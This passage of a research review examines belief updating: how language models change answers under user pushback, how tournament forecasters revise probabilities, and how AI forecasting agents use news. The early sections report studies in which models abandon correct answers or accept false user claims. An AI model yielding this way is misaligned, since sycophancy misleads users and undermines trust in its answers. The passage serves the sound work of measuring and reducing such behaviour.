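60 / (120 + 60) ≈ 33%

The chance was 20% before the challenge. If the answer survives, the chance falls to 140 / (680 + 140), or about 17%.

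The calculation is shorter with odds. A flip multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by the ratio of the flip rate for wrong answers to the flip rate for right answers. Here that ratio is 30/15 = 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2.

After a flip, the new answer is probably wrong, because the first answer was right in 67% of the flipped cases. A flip from a wrong answer may also lead to another wrong one. If 40 of the 60 flips from a wrong answer reach the right one, the new answer is right in only 22% of all flips, and neither answer is right in 11%. A flip is better evidence against the old answer than for the new one.

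Lee's results allow the same calculation with real rates. Lee reports how many wrong answers became right but not how many changed to a different wrong answer, so the figures in the final column are minimums.

| Model, questions and reply limit | Right answers that flipped | Wrong answers corrected | Chance the first answer was wrong | Chance after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 34% | At least 43% |
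| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 34% | At least 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC, 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | 14% | At least 69% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC, 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | 23% | At least 47% |

MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and ARC consists of school science questions. A change of answer was more informative when Qwen3-4B had room to reason. For OLMo-2 7B on ARC, the first answer was at least twice as likely to be wrong when the model changed it, even though accuracy fell slightly after the challenge.

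### How often models give way

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each depends on who objects, what the objection contains and which answers the study challenges. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. A request to reconsider changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and a direct contradiction changed between 15.5% and 34%. Despite the title, the models only answered follow-up messages, without using tools or making plans.

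The user contradicted every answer, and only two answers were possible, so the user was right whenever the model was wrong. This happened in 26.5% to 48.5% of reviews, depending on the model, yet Jittham calls the contradictions false. The published figures also conflict: the counts of harmful and helpful flips imply that contradiction lowered each model's accuracy by 8 to 21 points, but the accuracy table shows losses of 3.5 to 8.5 points. The flip rates are therefore only a rough guide.

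The wording of a false claim matters more than how forceful it sounds. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on questions they had first answered correctly. The table shows the average percentage of answers that the models changed to the wrong answer the user suggested. In the "same message" column, the user made the claim along with the question. In the other column, the user made it after the model had answered.

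| Form of pressure | Same message | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| A bare statement of the wrong answer | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| A claim to authority | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| An appeal to what others think | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| The user's belief | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| The user's strong conviction | 24.0 | 23.8 |

A bare statement may sway the model more than one beginning "I believe" because it reads as a fact about the question rather than an opinion. When Islam and colleagues reworded the prompts, bare statements and claims to authority remained the strongest forms, but the order of the weaker ones was uncertain. The experiment had no condition in which the model answered again without an objection. Its questions about medical images were yes/no, so any random change would match the user's answer and count as sycophancy.

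Newer models still yield to user pressure in longer conversations. In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a simulated user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the models abandoned a supported position under pressure in 33% of conversations. Rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed.

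A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in Lee's experiment, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. All eight models always updated on good evidence, with or without the accuracy prompt, so this test can't show whether the prompt made any of them more stubborn.

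Shapira and colleagues found large differences between models in willingness to update. They told each model that a user or a reliable source favoured a different answer from its own. The suggestion was right and the model wrong on half of the questions, and the reverse was true on the other half. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%.

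If both halves count equally, a model that accepted every correct suggestion and no false one would score 50%. Sonnet 5's 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but its 27% means that it also rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from reliable sources. Part of the difference may be that Opus 5 is more confident in its initial answers.

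Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases, which suggests that the models gave it too much weight as information, though training for approval could still have taught them to do so.

### Comparing the update with Bayes' rule

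For questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action was moral, an evaluator can't count how often the model switches to a right or wrong answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead compare the model's update with the one its own probabilities imply. They ask the model how likely a conclusion X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of X given E from these three numbers.

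Suppose the model answers 40%, 60% and 30%. The implied probability is

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

The evaluator then asks the model directly for the probability of X given E, in three ways: with no opinion attached, with a named third person who believes X, and with a user who believes X. If the model answers 65%, 70% and 80%, it has overshot by 8 points with no opinion attached. The rise from 65% to 70% is its response to another person's belief, and the rise from 70% to 80% is the extra weight it gives to the user's.

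Atwell and colleagues measure these steps in log odds. The extra weight given to the user was 1.16 for Llama-3.2-1B but only about 0.07 for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which changes a probability near 50% by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-4o mini shifted much more, by 0.32, in response to the third person's opinion. Without the third person in the test, all of that movement would have looked like deference to the user.

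The comparison with Bayes' rule is less reliable because it depends on how the evaluator asks for the probabilities. When the evaluator asked GPT-4o mini for them directly, its answers typically differed from those implied by Bayes' rule by 20 points. When the evaluator asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true, the difference was 42 points. Both errors occurred before anyone expressed an opinion, and they are large enough to hide a modest effect of pressure.

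The implied probability is also based only on E. A user's opinion can be weak evidence, so a model that weighs it reasonably will appear to depart from Bayes' rule. An evaluator could correct for this by also asking how likely the user would be to hold that opinion if X were true and if X were false. Like the coherence tests, the method can't detect a model whose probabilities are consistent but wrong.

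Kumaran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by stating how reliable the objector was. After Gemma 3 12B had chosen between two latitudes, they told it that another model, which was right a certain percentage of the time, had chosen the other option. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and the adviser's accuracy is r, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the answer is right = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

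The odds fall below 1 only when r is greater than p. The model should therefore switch if the adviser is more reliable than the model is confident. In the experiment, Gemma switched far too readily when it couldn't see its earlier answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
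| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question provides no information, so the switches in the top row are capitulation or noise. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule implies, while agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount.

When Gemma was shown its earlier answer, its confidence in that answer rose by 21 points, even though it had received no new information. Opposing advice changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the earlier answer was hidden. The same model can therefore give too much weight to its own answer or to disagreement, depending on the prompt.

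Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tried to train the switching rule into Qwen2.5-7B. They first used the usual mixture of examples, some rewarding resistance to pressure and others rewarding updates. As they gave the updating examples more weight, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of sources no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. Before training, it had accepted 67% of the reliable sources and rejected 52% of the useless ones. The training changed how readily the model deferred but did not teach it to tell reliable sources from useless ones.

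They then trained the model on examples that varied both the source's stated reliability and the strength of the model's own evidence. It made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%, and required a more reliable source when its own evidence was stronger. But it relied on the source's own claim about its accuracy, even when a separate audit contradicted it, so a user could still sway the model by claiming to be right 95% of the time.

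## How accurate human forecasters update

People who forecast world events must also decide how much to change their forecasts when news arrives, and tournaments have recorded many of these decisions along with the outcomes. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Volunteers gave a probability and could revise it until the question closed.

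Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used these records to find out which updating habits are associated with accuracy. They studied 515 people who worked alone and each updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. The tournament had 481 questions, with a median duration of 81 days. On average, a participant made two forecasts per question, and an update moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

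### Three updating habits

Atanasov and colleagues measured three things about each person:

- frequency, the number of forecasts per question, counting the first one but not restatements;
- size, the average change from one forecast to the next, ignoring direction;
- restating, the share of all forecasts that simply re-entered the previous number.

Someone who enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% has a frequency of 3, an average update of 28 points and a restating rate of 25%.

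A surprising event can force a large update and also worsen the forecaster's score, which would make large updates look like a sign of poor skill. To avoid this, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the split 50 times. The habits were at least as stable as accuracy, with correlations between halves of 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for restating and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

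The table splits people at the median for frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and for size (19 points). It uses the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, in which a constant 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5.

| Updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
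| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't, so higher is better. The Brier score equals a constant set by the questions (0.583), plus the calibration error, minus discrimination. Discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap in Brier scores between the best and worst groups, so the best group's advantage came mostly from telling which events would happen, and only slightly from matching its probabilities to real frequencies.

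Restating an old forecast was associated with lower accuracy, but the evidence is weaker. The simple correlation between restating and the Brier score was only 0.04. The association appeared when Atanasov and colleagues compared people who updated equally often, but chance could explain it once they also controlled for scores on intelligence and knowledge tests.

Update size adds little information about a forecaster's accuracy once their track record is known. When the researchers controlled for each person's accuracy on the other half of the questions, the coefficient for update size fell by about three-quarters. Small updates are therefore most useful as a sign of skill when few questions have resolved.

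### Starting well and improving later

A forecaster can score well by starting with a good forecast or by improving a poor one. Atanasov and colleagues separated the two by scoring each person's first and last forecasts on a question. The table shows how a difference of one standard deviation in each habit related to a person's score, which was measured relative to other people on the same question. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

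| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent updates | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| Larger updates | +0.12 | +0.04 |

Small updates mainly identified people whose first forecasts were already accurate, partly because someone who starts further from the truth needs a larger update to reach the same accurate forecast. Suppose two people both end at 5% on an event that doesn't happen, but one started at 20% and the other at 60%. The first person had an initial Brier score of 0.08 and updated by 15 points. The second had a worse initial score, 0.72, and updated by 55 points.

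Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. Some of that advantage must come from timing, because their last forecasts tend to be closer to the deadline, when the answer is easier to predict. But frequency still predicted accuracy when Atanasov and colleagues compared only forecasts from the final third of each question's duration, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. People who made small updates were no more active than others, but they scored higher on tests of reasoning.

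The link between small updates and accuracy may also depend on how often nothing changes. In 73% of the questions the researchers could classify, the event had a deadline and nothing changed before it. A low first forecast followed by small downward steps does well on such questions. On the remaining questions, the coefficient for update size was about a third as large and could be due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of those questions, so the analysis could have missed a real link.

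### Why "make small updates" is poor advice

If small updates caused accuracy, shrinking everyone's updates should improve their scores. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by rescaling the updates in each sequence of forecasts to between 70% and 130% of their actual size. For example, the sequence 25%, 45%, 9% contains changes of +20 and −36 points. At 130%, these become +26 and −46.8 points, so the sequence becomes 25%, 51%, 4.2%. They limited results to between 0% and 100%, then scored the last forecast.

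Shrinking the updates made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by about 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. The other 10% would not have improved with either change.

Apart from the cut-offs, this is the same as multiplying the total change between the first and last forecasts by k. The best k equals the update slope, so the slope for these forecasters was slightly above 1, meaning they moved in the right direction but not quite far enough. Even people who made small updates would have gained about 0.7% from larger ones.

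Enlarging everyone's updates would have improved the average Brier score by less than 0.001. The choice of forecaster mattered far more. The last forecasts of people who made small updates had an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for people who made large ones.

### The effect of training

The project randomly assigned about half of its participants to an hour of training in probability. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, combine several sources and revise their forecasts in response to news. It didn't tell them to make small updates. Training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained participants' updates were 12% smaller. They also made 15% more forecasts per question, but that difference could be due to chance.

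Atanasov and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of training's benefit came through each habit. This method multiplies the effect of training on a habit by the association between that habit and accuracy. Training reduced update size by 0.22 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of update size was associated with a score 0.13 worse. The product, 0.029, is 29% of training's total effect of 0.098, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. The estimate for update frequency is 17%, with an interval from −2% to 35%.

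The project randomised training but not update size, so these percentages measure how much of the gain smaller updates caused only if nothing besides training affects both update size and accuracy. That is a strong assumption, because a better first forecast both improves accuracy and leads to smaller updates. If training improved first forecasts, the analysis would wrongly attribute part of the gain to smaller updates. The researchers suggest that learning to use past frequencies may have made participants' first forecasts more accurate.

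Another difficulty is that the sample includes only people who updated on at least ten questions, and training may have affected who did so. The trained and untrained people in the sample may therefore differ in ways that the original random assignment would have balanced.

### Too much movement from updates that stop short

Augenblick and Rabin found the 20% excess movement by applying their movement test to forecasts from this tournament. The data covered 3,408 forecasters and 291 events, and 64% of the forecasters moved their forecasts too much.

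Many participants hadn't entered 0% or 100% after an event was settled, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each record. The excess was still 32% without that step, so the final jump to certainty did not create it. Random error in the stated probabilities is also unlikely to explain the excess, because the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%. People who showed more excess movement in the first half of the year also tended to show more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

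The simulation, in which slightly larger updates improved the last forecast, considers only the change from the first forecast to the last. The movement test also counts every revision in between and the final step to the outcome. Excess movement is therefore compatible with the simulation's result, though the two seem to conflict. A forecaster can fail both tests in at least two ways.

One is to start with too much confidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, then revises to 80%. The revision covers half the distance it should, so its update slope is 2. Average movement, including the step to the outcome, is

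0.1² + 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.23

The initial uncertainty was only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so movement is far too high even though the update was too small.

The other is to take detours. Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%, and an irrelevant story moves the forecast to 70% or 30% at random. Then solid evidence arrives that justifies either 70% or 30%, but the forecaster disregards the story and settles at 65% or 35%. The slope from first to last forecast is the justified move divided by the actual one, 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.33. The average movement over the two updates and the step to the outcome is 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.2125 = 0.315, which exceeds the initial uncertainty of 0.25.

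Atanasov and colleagues' participants averaged only one update per question, so they had few chances to make detours. Overconfident first forecasts are therefore probably the more common cause of their excess movement. The researchers ran the movement test themselves and found an excess of 0.074 per question for people who made large updates and 0.006 for people who made small ones. Chance could explain the smaller excess.

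### Weak and strong news

The strength of the evidence also affects whether people update too much. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat it as closer to medium strength than it is.

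If S is the size of the change in log odds that the evidence justifies, the average participant behaved as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

A card that should have moved a 50% belief to 50.5% had more than twice its proper effect, while one that should have moved it to 95% had about two-thirds of its proper effect, moving it to only 88%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but Augenblick and colleagues note that in comparable studies, each piece of evidence was strong enough that it should have moved a 50% belief to at least 60%.

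They found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans how a basket changed a team's chance of winning. The fans overreacted in the first quarter, when a basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game. Prices in sports betting and in options on the US stock market also moved too much when the outcome was far off. As it drew near, they moved by the right amount or too little. The market evidence is less direct, because the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

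This pattern could help explain the tournament results. Most daily news about a distant deadline is weak, so forecasters would move too much in response to it and then too little when something decisive happened. Nobody appears to have rated the strength of the news behind each tournament update, so this remains a conjecture, but one piece of evidence fits it. In the card experiment, people who scored lower on a short test of careful reasoning misjudged the strength of evidence more. Atanasov and colleagues included a similar test in their intelligence measure, and people who scored higher on that measure made smaller updates.

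### When small adjustments do harm

Many companies have software predict the demand for each product, and planners then adjust the predictions by hand. In a study of these forecasts, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found, however, that small adjustments reduced accuracy and larger ones improved it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales.

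The planners often adjusted the software's forecasts. An earlier paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reported that three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of forecasts, while a retailer adjusted 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) drew on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and concluded that planners adjusted too much.

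People may make unhelpful adjustments to forecasts partly because they see patterns in random variation. In a laboratory experiment described in the 2006 paper, participants kept adjusting statistical forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. A large adjustment is more likely to have a definite cause, such as a planned promotion that is missing from the software's data.

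Atanasov and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the findings on planners. Tournament forecasters revised their own estimates, and they may have judged the reliability of those estimates better than planners judged the reliability of a program's output. The tournament also rewarded only accuracy, while planners may make small changes to show colleagues that they are paying attention.

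Atanasov and colleagues compared people and found that those who typically made small updates were more accurate, whereas Fildes and colleagues compared individual adjustments and found that small ones did more harm than large ones. Both findings can be true, because someone with a good first forecast rarely needs a large update, while a small change made for no good reason adds error to any forecast.

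### How much of the improvement is less noise

The size of a forecaster's updates alone can't show whether they have learned more or merely become less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates these possibilities. It divides variation in the forecasts into information, which correlates with the outcomes, and noise, which doesn't. It also estimates bias, the tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average.

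They illustrate the model with two fair coins and the question of whether both will land heads. With no information about the tosses, the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss forecasts 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variance of these forecasts and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all the variation is information.

Another forecaster hears two results and thinks they are from the two coins, but one is from an unrelated toss. This person forecasts 100% after hearing two heads and 0% otherwise. The covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875, so 0.125 of the variance is noise. As updates from 25%, these forecasts have a slope of 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one-third. Their average Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) is 0.25, worse than the 0.1875 from always forecasting 25%, because the noise raises the score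 by more than the useful information lowers it.

The full model applies the same idea to a hidden scale. An event happens if the sum of all relevant signals is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that sum. Satopää and colleagues estimated the average bias, information and noise of two groups at a time. They then divided the difference in the groups' Brier scores among these three factors by switching one factor at a time from one group's value to the other's, and averaging each factor's effect over the six possible orders.

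They applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Besides training, the project had randomly assigned some people to teams. It also gathered the top 2% of performers each year into teams of "superforecasters". The table shows how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as a share of the gain |
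|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 82% |
| Teams, without training | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 59% |
| Teams, with training | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 51% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every row, even for training, which the project had designed mainly to reduce bias. Lower noise may also help explain why trained people made smaller updates, since random error in successive forecasts makes the changes between them larger. But the model uses one forecast per person on each question, so it doesn't measure how noise affected anyone's updates.

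"Noise" here also includes most overconfidence. Consistently giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100% is a systematic error, but the model classifies most of it as noise because it makes forecasts vary more than they should. Training that made people less overconfident would therefore appear as a reduction in noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate could also include patterns their model fails to describe. The model did recover the correct values from simulated data, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

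The superforecasters' results may partly reflect selection, because they earned their places with good scores. In roughly the last ten days before a question was settled, their average forecast also fell below the true frequency of change, and they became more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were lowering their forecasts to compete for first place. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can say 0.5% and score slightly better 95% of the time, but the extra penalty when the event happens is about 35 times as large as that gain.

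Forecasters can also reduce noise without changing how anyone updates. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that a simple average of many people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and extract more information.

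## How language models update forecasts as evidence arrives

Language models now forecast the same kinds of events as the people in those tournaments, often using a search tool to find news. A model's June forecast is usually more accurate than its March forecast of the same event, but that doesn't show that the model updates well. By June the event is closer and less is uncertain, so a model that forecast from scratch in June, without seeing its March forecast, would probably improve too.

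*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The models made forecasts as of several past dates, and for each date they could search only articles published by then. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where assigning equal probability to every option scores 0.771.

| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
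|---|---|---|
| Models without search | 0.769 | About the same |
| Models with search, starting afresh at each date | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with search and a notebook from earlier dates | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

Models without search didn't improve, so the other models' gains came from news and not from the date alone. But the market improved much more, and its lead over the models that started afresh grew from 0.07 to 0.17. Part of that lead may come from information outside the news archive.

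The models that started afresh never revised anything, so they are the forecasting equivalent of the resampling baseline. Carrying a notebook was no better overall than starting afresh, since it improved the Brier scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but mainly because it gave usable forecasts more often. Where it gave usable forecasts both with and without the notebook, the notebook made its score 0.001 worse. The clearest benefit was lower cost, which fell by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models.

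### Controls for forecasts made at different dates

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same question and date, with and without the new article | A change due only to the passage of time |
| An irrelevant article, or articles shuffled between questions | A tendency to move after reading anything |
| The old forecast, carried forward unchanged | Updates that do more harm than good |
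| A market or crowd forecast from the same date | An improvement that merely keeps pace with other forecasters |
| A check of the retrieved text for later information | A forecast that relies on a leaked outcome |

The passage of time can justify an update. In the earlier example of an event with a 1% chance of happening on each of 30 days, the correct forecast falls from 26% to 14% if the event hasn't happened after 15 days. A model is right to lower its forecast accordingly, but this drop should not be attributed to an article that happened to arrive on day 15. The evaluator should therefore ask for the day-15 forecast twice, once with the article and once without it.

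Ye and colleagues also compared periods with different amounts of news, measured by how many newly dated items the other models had recorded in their notebooks. Brier scores for models that started afresh improved by 0.007 from one date to the next when there was the least new evidence, and by 0.071 when there was the most. This suggests that the models used the news, but the comparison can't replace a test with irrelevant articles. The gains may also be smaller on ordinary dates, because the researchers favoured dates when the market moved or the news was heavy.

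Leaks of information from after the forecast date are hard to eliminate. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a search engine's date filter, a language model to screen the results, data tools that stopped at the forecast date, and a block on websites used to settle the questions. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks are independent, an agent that reads 20 results has a 26% chance of seeing at least one, though not every leak reveals the outcome.

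Evidence can also leak the outcome without stating it. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models increasing amounts of evidence, written by another language model, on 40 resolved questions. When the writing model was given the outcome and told not to state it, the average probability on the correct answer rose from 52% to 69%, compared with a rise from 52% to 57% when it wasn't given the outcome. An audit found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of the evidence written with the outcome. The evidence written without the outcome may have been weaker, but either way the size of the measured update depends heavily on how the evaluator prepares the evidence.

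### EvolveCast and the human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' updates with those of forecasters on the website Metaculus. Their test, EvolveCast, consists of 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes/no question with a news item. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts. To find moments when news might have arrived, they looked for new comments under a question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article most similar to it.

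Each model forecast the question twice, rating the event's likelihood from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). The first prompt gave the date of the question, and the second gave the date of the article and a short excerpt. Yuan and colleagues then checked whether the model's and the crowd's forecasts had moved in the same direction, counting no change as a direction, and calculated the squared difference between their changes. They tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, along with the corresponding base models.

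| Model family | Direction matched, base model | Direction matched, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama, 8B | 22.0% | 33.6% |

Random guessing among up, down and unchanged would match the crowd's direction a third of the time, so even the best results are close to chance. Each model's change typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points. On average, every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it read the news than before.

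The models did better when the prompt asked whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. With this prompt, the Llama reasoning model matched the crowd 49% of the time, which suggests that subtracting one rough rating from another missed some of what the model could infer. Its match rate fell to 44% when it was given all the news items since the question opened instead of only the latest.

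Yuan and colleagues conclude that models respond too little to news, the opposite of the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found in models running biochemical searches. The study's design makes this conclusion uncertain. A squared difference doesn't show whether a model moved too little or too much, and the main results omit the score of a model that never changes its forecast. The crowd could also read everything published between the two dates, while the model received one excerpt. A crowd movement of 2 points counted as a change, but the model's smallest possible change was about 10 points. The questions date from after October 2023, and the models came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

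A model can agree with a crowd and still be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues chose the crowd as the benchmark because the outcome isn't known when the model updates. If an event with a 10% chance happens, scoring against the outcome gives a forecast of 100% a better score than a forecast of 10%, even though 10% was the right probability. Over many questions, though, the model with the right probabilities tends to get the better Brier score.

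The main advantage of scoring against the crowd is that it removes the luck of individual outcomes, so an evaluator needs fewer questions. But it also treats the crowd's errors as correct. Suppose a poll justifies raising a forecast from 40% to 60%, but the crowd moves only to 50%. A model that moves to 60% gets the same penalty as one that stays at 40%. Average forecasts often move too little, as in the inflation surveys, so this error could be common. Evaluators can check for it by also scoring updates on resolved questions against the outcomes.

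### Forecasts recorded during research

Evaluators can avoid the problem of changing dates by recording how a forecast changes within one research session. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, recorded these changes for a 35-billion-parameter model that forecast live questions in late August and September 2026. From time to time, the model wrote down its probabilities, evidence and remaining questions, and the system then deleted the raw search results. The researchers trained one version with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and another with GRPO. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale for the first and last recorded forecasts.

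| Questions | PPO, first → last | GRPO, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

The PPO model improved on all three sets but gained little on average in the last quarter of its recorded updates. The model controls when it stops, so a session should tend to end when there is little left to find. The small late gains therefore do not necessarily mean that it used late evidence badly.

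The GRPO model got slightly worse on ForecastBench while its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, so its update slope there must have been below ½. Its gain of 0.005 on FutureX is too small to mean much, since a single question on which the forecast moved from 50% to a correct 100% would produce it.

Some of the improvement may come from copying the market. In one of the two sessions that Chai and colleagues describe, the model forecast whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. It gave 98% after finding a reported high of $189.33. It then noticed that only prices after the market opened counted, saw a market price implying that no was more likely, and lowered its forecast to 45%. The answer was no. In the other session, the model raised a forecast from 4% to 94% after finding relevant facts about a television episode and a high market price for yes. Both revisions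 improved the forecast, but we can't tell from either session what the model would have concluded without the market price.

### Free-text and explicit Bayesian updating

In all these systems, the model reads the evidence and writes a new probability without a formula. In April 2026, Murphy compared this approach with explicit use of Bayes' rule. Murphy's free-text agent took up to ten steps, such as searching or reading a page. After each step it wrote a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The Bayesian version received the same evidence in the same order.

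A language model can't easily state how probable a particular search result would be if the event will happen or if it won't, so Murphy had it rate how typical the result would be in each case, from 0 to 10. Each rating came from a separate call. The weight of the result is then

weight = ln((rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5))

where the 0.5 prevents infinite weights. The weights add up to change the log odds:

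new log odds = initial log odds + α × sum of weights

Murphy also tried asking the model directly for the ratio of the two probabilities, but its answers were too extreme and often in the wrong direction.

The factor α is there because pieces of evidence are rarely independent. Suppose an article gets ratings of 8 and 5. Its weight is 0.44, which raises a 50% forecast to 61% if α is 1. If three articles repeat the same press release and each gets those ratings, the forecast rises to 79%, because rating each article separately counts the press release three times. Bayes' rule avoids this because the second article's weight depends on how likely that article is given the first. A copy is about equally likely whether or not the event will happen, so its weight should be close to zero.

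Setting α to 0.35 brings the forecast after three copies back to 61%, but a single independent article then raises the forecast only to 54%. A more precise solution is to show the model the earlier evidence when it rates each new result. Murphy tried both approaches on 80 questions. The table shows the published results, converted to Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | Best α | Brier score |
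|---|---|---|
| Initial forecast only | – | 0.136 |
| Each result rated separately | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Each result rated with the full text of earlier results | 0 | 0.136 |
| Each result rated with the agent's notes on earlier evidence | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Summaries rated with earlier summaries and the agent's notes | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Free-text updating | – | 0.088 |

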